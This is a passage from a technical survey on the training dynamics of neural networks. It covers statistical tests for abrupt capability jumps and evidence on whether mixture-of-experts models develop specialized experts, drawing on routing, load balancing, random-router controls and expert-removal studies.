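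The patch also supplies much of the solution, because the recorded pattern comes from a model that can already locate the answer in this text. For a stricter test, researchers could choose the heads on one set of texts, patch them on another, and compare the result with patching 16 randomly chosen heads. They could also patch the old attention patterns into the later snapshot. If the ability disappeared, that would show it depends on the new patterns.

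Experiments on artificial tasks, where the researchers knew the correct attention pattern, support the same explanation. In one task, ordinary models had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, but models whose attention was biased towards the correct pattern learned the task in under 1,000. Biasing attention towards a random pattern would be a useful control, like the random rotation in the grokking experiments. Baherwani and colleagues note that their language models are small and the abilities elementary, so the explanation may not extend to more sophisticated abilities.

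### Testing whether a curve really jumps

Change-point tests are used to detect when a series of measurements changes. A common one, the CUSUM test, compares the averages before and after every possible split and checks whether the largest difference is bigger than noise would produce. *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the null model is a series with no change.

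A constant score is the wrong null model for a network that is learning. Suppose eight successive snapshots score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. The best split is in the middle, where the average rises from 25 to 65. If each score has a standard error of 5, this difference of 40 is more than eleven times its standard error, so the test detects a very clear change even though the score rose by the same amount every time.

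*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM and related methods to date when models begin to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. These methods can give a useful date, but a significant result doesn't show that the change was abrupt. Aoyama and colleagues' method, which fits connected straight lines and takes the first bend as the onset, has the same limitation. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) date the start of a breakthrough to the point of greatest acceleration, but every curve has such a point, whether or not the change was abrupt.

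A better null model is a smooth S-curve. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) fits training curves with an S-curve defined by its lowest level, highest level, midpoint and steepness. But a curve with unlimited steepness can match a perfect jump, so researchers need to estimate the steepness separately. One possible way is to use the equation for the two-weight unit. If the unit's multiplier doubles every 1,000 steps early in the flat stretch, the equation predicts that the climb from 10% to 90% will take about 6.3 doubling times, or 6,300 steps, so a climb that took 500 steps would need another explanation.

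The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Fit an S-curve with this steepness to the scores.
2. Add a jump at whichever snapshot improves the fit most, and record the improvement.
3. Simulate many training curves from the smooth S-curve with realistic noise, and search each one for its best jump in the same way.
4. The p-value is the share of simulated curves in which adding a jump improves the fit at least as much as in the real one.

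*Euclidean mirrors and first-order changepoints in network time series* (2024) uses simulation in this way to test for a change of slope, with a straight line as its null model.

The snapshots must also be close enough together. After the first 1,000 steps, the Pythia models have only one snapshot per 1,000 steps, so any rise that starts and finishes between two snapshots looks instantaneous. Uneven spacing is a separate problem. *The Ignition Index* (2026) reports a change at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model but none in a larger one, yet nine of its 19 snapshots come from the first 128 steps and the other ten cover almost all of training. According to the paper, some extreme early values are also probably artefacts of its curve fitting.

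Graphs with a logarithmic time axis can make steady progress look sudden. If a score rises by the same amount at every step, 90% of its total gain falls in the last tenfold stretch of the axis.

Averages can also have the opposite effect and hide jumps within one model, as they can across many models. Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for these jumps in a model learning three-digit addition. They grouped examples by their error curves, which separated the digit positions. When they also split the changes in error by the direction in which the weights moved, they found another group, made up of examples that required carrying a digit.

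A capability that appears suddenly isn't necessarily sophisticated either. In a single training run described in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), features that depended on one word appeared suddenly, while syntax and other features that combine several words developed gradually.

### Testing on new data

Whether or not a curve jumps, researchers can test the snapshots from before and after the rise on new examples where any shortcut the model might be using fails. Ordinary test examples won't reveal a starved feature if the dominant feature still predicts the answers. The new examples need to leave out the dominant feature or have the two features point to different answers.

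Suppose a model is given a text in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. If the model completes it with "Mary", it may have worked out who received the drink, or it may just favour the name Mary. Swapping the names throughout the text separates the two explanations, because the right answer is now "John". A model that always favours Mary would get only one of the two versions right, however suddenly it began to favour her name. Jeong and colleagues' test pairs were new combinations of permutations that the network had already seen in training. Success on them shows that the network learned how to combine those 120 permutations, but it couldn't handle a symbol that had never appeared in training.

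## Specialized experts inside a language model

Features compete inside any network during training, but some language models also contain sub-networks that compete for tokens. In these mixture-of-experts models, many layers have a set of such sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Despite their name, the experts start with the same structure and random weights, and feedback during training could give them lasting shares of the tokens without making any of them a specialist in law, chemistry or anything else.

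### Collapse and load balancing

For each token, the router scores every expert, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a layer has two experts, and the router sends each token to the one with the higher probability. If it gives expert A 51% and expert B 49% on Python code, A gets all of those tokens. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that the language-modelling loss depends only on the experts that ran, so only A learns from these tokens. As A gets better at code, training raises the probability that the router assigns to A for code.

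If B has a similar small lead on everything else, this loop produces two specialists. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao et al., 2026) introduces two training losses meant to strengthen the process, in which a slight preference sharpens the routing and sharper routing gives each expert a purer set of examples. But if A leads on every kind of token, the same loop sends every token to A, and B learns nothing. This is called collapse, and early systems were prone to it.

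GShard and Switch, two systems from the early 2020s, countered collapse with a load-balancing loss, which is still common. With N experts, the loss equals N × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + ... + f_N p_N), where f is an expert's share of the tokens and p is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, and p equal to f for each, the loss is 1 if they share the tokens equally, 2.08 if one gets 70% and the others 10% each, and 4 if one gets all of them. Other methods assign every expert exactly the same number of tokens, or raise the scores of neglected experts.

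Random assignment would also bring this loss down to 1, so balanced traffic is not evidence of specialization. Heavy traffic to one expert is also not evidence that it is more skilled. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models with eight experts per layer and no balancing loss. The busiest expert in a layer took 45.3% of the traffic on average, compared with 12.5% under an even split. With a random router that was frozen during training, the busiest expert still took 44.9%. A frozen router can't learn which expert is better, although the rest of the network can learn to change the router's inputs.

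Fixing routing collapse doesn't necessarily improve results. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a model for recognizing emotions had seven experts but could end up using fewer than two. A change to the router's input raised the entropy of expert usage to 2.23 times its previous value. The router also began sending different emotions to different experts, but accuracy did not detectably improve.

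### What experts respond to

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert has a single topic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups.

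In the deepest layers tested, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups on average in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, two openly available models. The features of a single-topic expert would all fall into one group. One expert responded to C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as to herbs and spices.

Random assignment would give about 16.6 groups. The results from Lasy and colleagues are about a third lower, although they describe the difference as slight. A gap of this size suggests that experts have some thematic coherence. However, 16.6 assumes that all 50 groups are the same size. If ten of them held 70% of the features, random assignment would give only about 13. Shuffling the real features among the experts would be a better null model. The count also gives every feature equal weight, so an expert that handled mostly Spanish could look as mixed as one that handled several kinds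 of text equally often.

The experts respond to a mix of content, but their activations are still partly predictable. Another language model used written explanations of the experts to predict which passages would activate them. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always answering "active".

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing may also split topics across experts. A single text is usually about one topic, so spreading its tokens over all the experts gives each expert a piece of every topic.

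### A router to compare against

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) studied this effect of balancing using clearly divided data. They trained models on Wikipedia text in eight languages, including Korean, Hebrew and Thai, chosen for their different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, so a reference router could reserve four experts for each language.

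Digits, punctuation and names appear in every language, so the researchers trained a classifier to find the tokens that clearly belong to one language. The reference router sends the clearest half of the tokens to the experts for their language and learns where to send the rest. This gave a lower loss on new text than any fully learned router they tested. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the worst result. The reference is the best of several splits they tried, and a better one may exist.

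The study measured specialization by routing purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. An expert whose tokens are 70% Thai and 30% Hindi scores 0.7. Random routing would give an average of about 0.125.

Across 98 configurations, the number of texts over which the router had to balance its traffic mattered most. Balancing within a single text forced Thai tokens onto all 32 experts and lowered purity, while balancing over up to 64 texts let experts specialize and kept the overall traffic even. The choice among four balancing methods made little difference. In a model with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 texts produced equally even traffic, but loss was lower with more texts.

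On the eight-language data, small models with a better combination of purity and even traffic had lower loss. When Falke and colleagues trained the same configurations on an ordinary mix of text, loss did not follow this pattern. They conclude that ordinary loss is too insensitive to compare routers at small scale. Alternatively, clean separation may help less when the data have no clean divisions.

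Giving experts clear roles can leave accuracy unchanged, as it did for the teams of agents with assigned roles. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, trained one-layer models on sentences generated from 50 types of fact. With the usual training loss, each type of fact was spread over many experts, and adding a load-balancing loss didn't change this. A loss that penalized the router for sending a token to any expert other than the one assigned to its task made the routing much clearer. Accuracy was similar in most settings, and typically slightly higher with more experts. The clearer routing confirms that the router learned its assignments, but the similar accuracy means these models could do the task about as well without such visible specialists.

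### Training with random routing

A router that makes a new random choice of experts for every token provides a null model without specialization, because every expert trains on the same mixture of tokens. A frozen random router, by contrast, sends similar tokens to the same expert, which can adapt to them, so this control tests only whether the router needs to learn.

Mohamud and colleagues tried both kinds of random router. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares learned routers with a frozen random one and with hash routing, a fixed rule that isn't learned. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better). The models and training data differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

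| Routing | Mohamud and colleagues | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learned router | 26.7 | 32.76 |
| Frozen random router | 27.0 | 35.03 |
| Hash routing | – | 36.04 |
| New random choice for each token | 34.6 | – |
| Ordinary model without experts | 33.6 | 34.49 |

In the first column, almost all the benefit came from sending similar tokens to the same experts, and hardly any from learning where to send them. When the experts were chosen at random each time, the model did slightly worse than one without experts, even though it ran two full-sized sub-networks per token instead of one. This is good evidence that the experts in the other models had developed useful differences, though these needn't match any topic a person would recognize.

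Learned routing had a clearer advantage over frozen routing in the second column. Part of this advantage came from the standard router's size. The best router of a design with less than a fifth as many parameters reached 33.93. The frozen and hash results come from one run each, and each expert had only one hidden unit.

Researchers can also switch to random routing after training, which takes much less compute. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) did this one layer at a time, and every model got worse, so the experts were not interchangeable. But experts with arbitrary, useless differences would also fail when they received each other's tokens, so this test is not a substitute for training a model with random routing.

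An expert can have a useful speciality that the router doesn't use well. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compared the router's choices with other sets of experts that required the same computation. The router chose well on tokens where the model was confident, but better choices existed on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. This comparison is weaker evidence, because picking the best of many alternatives after seeing the right answer will always find some improvement. The stronger evidence is that retraining only the last layer's router, with every expert frozen, changed success rates on competition mathematics.

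### Removing experts

If an expert specializes in Arabic, removing it should damage the model's Arabic much more than its other languages. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this on Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and uses eight of its 128 routed experts per token. They chose six groups of 16 experts by how strongly each expert's traffic favoured a subject, and recorded their predictions before removing any.

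A group counted as a speciality if removing it did more damage to its own subject than removing 16 random experts typically did, and no more than a third as much damage elsewhere. The researchers compared languages with languages and skills with skills. The table shows increases in loss:

| Group removed | Own subject | Threshold from random removals | Largest increase elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
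| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics met both conditions, but Spanish did so by just 0.002. When the researchers allowed for sampling error, only Arabic still met them. An increase of 1.80 in loss multiplies perplexity by about six.

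The mathematics group also looked different when measured by accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and 11 on a general exam, so the damage was not confined to mathematics. These tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Arabic may be an easy case because its script sets it apart, as in the routing testbed.

Removing random experts is a lenient comparison, because removing experts chosen for handling a lot of Arabic will affect more Arabic tokens. A stricter null model would remove experts that handle just as much Arabic but don't favour it over other languages.

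However, traffic is a poor guide to an expert's importance on individual tokens. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ranked the experts active on a token by a measure such as overall traffic, then tested removing the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. None of four such measures reliably identified the more important expert in any of three models, though the samples were too small to rule out weak effects.

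Redundancy among experts partly explains this. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts from one layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, compared with 0.431 in the last layer. A removal test can therefore miss an expert's real speciality because other experts compensate for its removal.

Some experts may specialize in something narrower than a subject. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) removed experts that seemed to hold particular facts. In GLM-4.5-Air, this made the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Removing random experts, or those identified for other questions, had much less effect.

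*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that experts specialise in broad subjects. It reports at least one mathematics expert in each of ten models, on the grounds that activating that expert improved answers to mathematics questions. This shows that an expert can help with mathematics, but to be a specialist, it must also help less with other subjects.

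### Matching experts across seeds

Retraining a model with a new seed shows whether the same specialities return. Researchers must first match the experts between runs, because expert 5 in one run may correspond to expert 12 in another. *PRISM* (2026) trained a vision model to learn from several existing "teacher" models. It matched experts with Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and found that similar groups of experts served the same teachers in every run. Because matching searches for similar pairs, it creates some agreement by itself, so researchers should apply it to random data too.

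We can estimate the size of this effect for Ternovtsii and Bilak's models. They listed the 20 vocabulary items most closely tied to each expert and found its best match among 1,024 experts in a second run. The overlap (shared items divided by distinct items across the two lists) averaged 0.13 to 0.15, or about five shared items out of 20. The best of 1,024 random lists would typically share one item, for an overlap of about 0.03, so the agreement is about five times what chance would produce. Their own comparison implies about 500 times because it uses 0.0003, the expected overlap of only two random lists.

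The matched experts' weights were no more alike than chance would predict. This is not very surprising, because each training run also arranges its internal coordinates differently. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) presents a method for aligning the weights of separately trained models.

The degree of specialization sometimes depends on the seed. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic that included adding 7 and adding 1, and measured how well the choice of expert predicted the operation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over five seeds was 0.28, far above the 0.0008 expected by chance, but the standard deviation was 0.20. In some runs one expert took nearly all the +7 tokens, and in others several shared them. The paper suggests that whichever expert happens to receive more +7 tokens early on gets reinforced in that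 role.

Removing the expert that handled the most +7 tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points on +7 and only 6 on +1. So although an early accident may have determined which expert handled the most +7 tokens, the model came to depend on what that expert learned.
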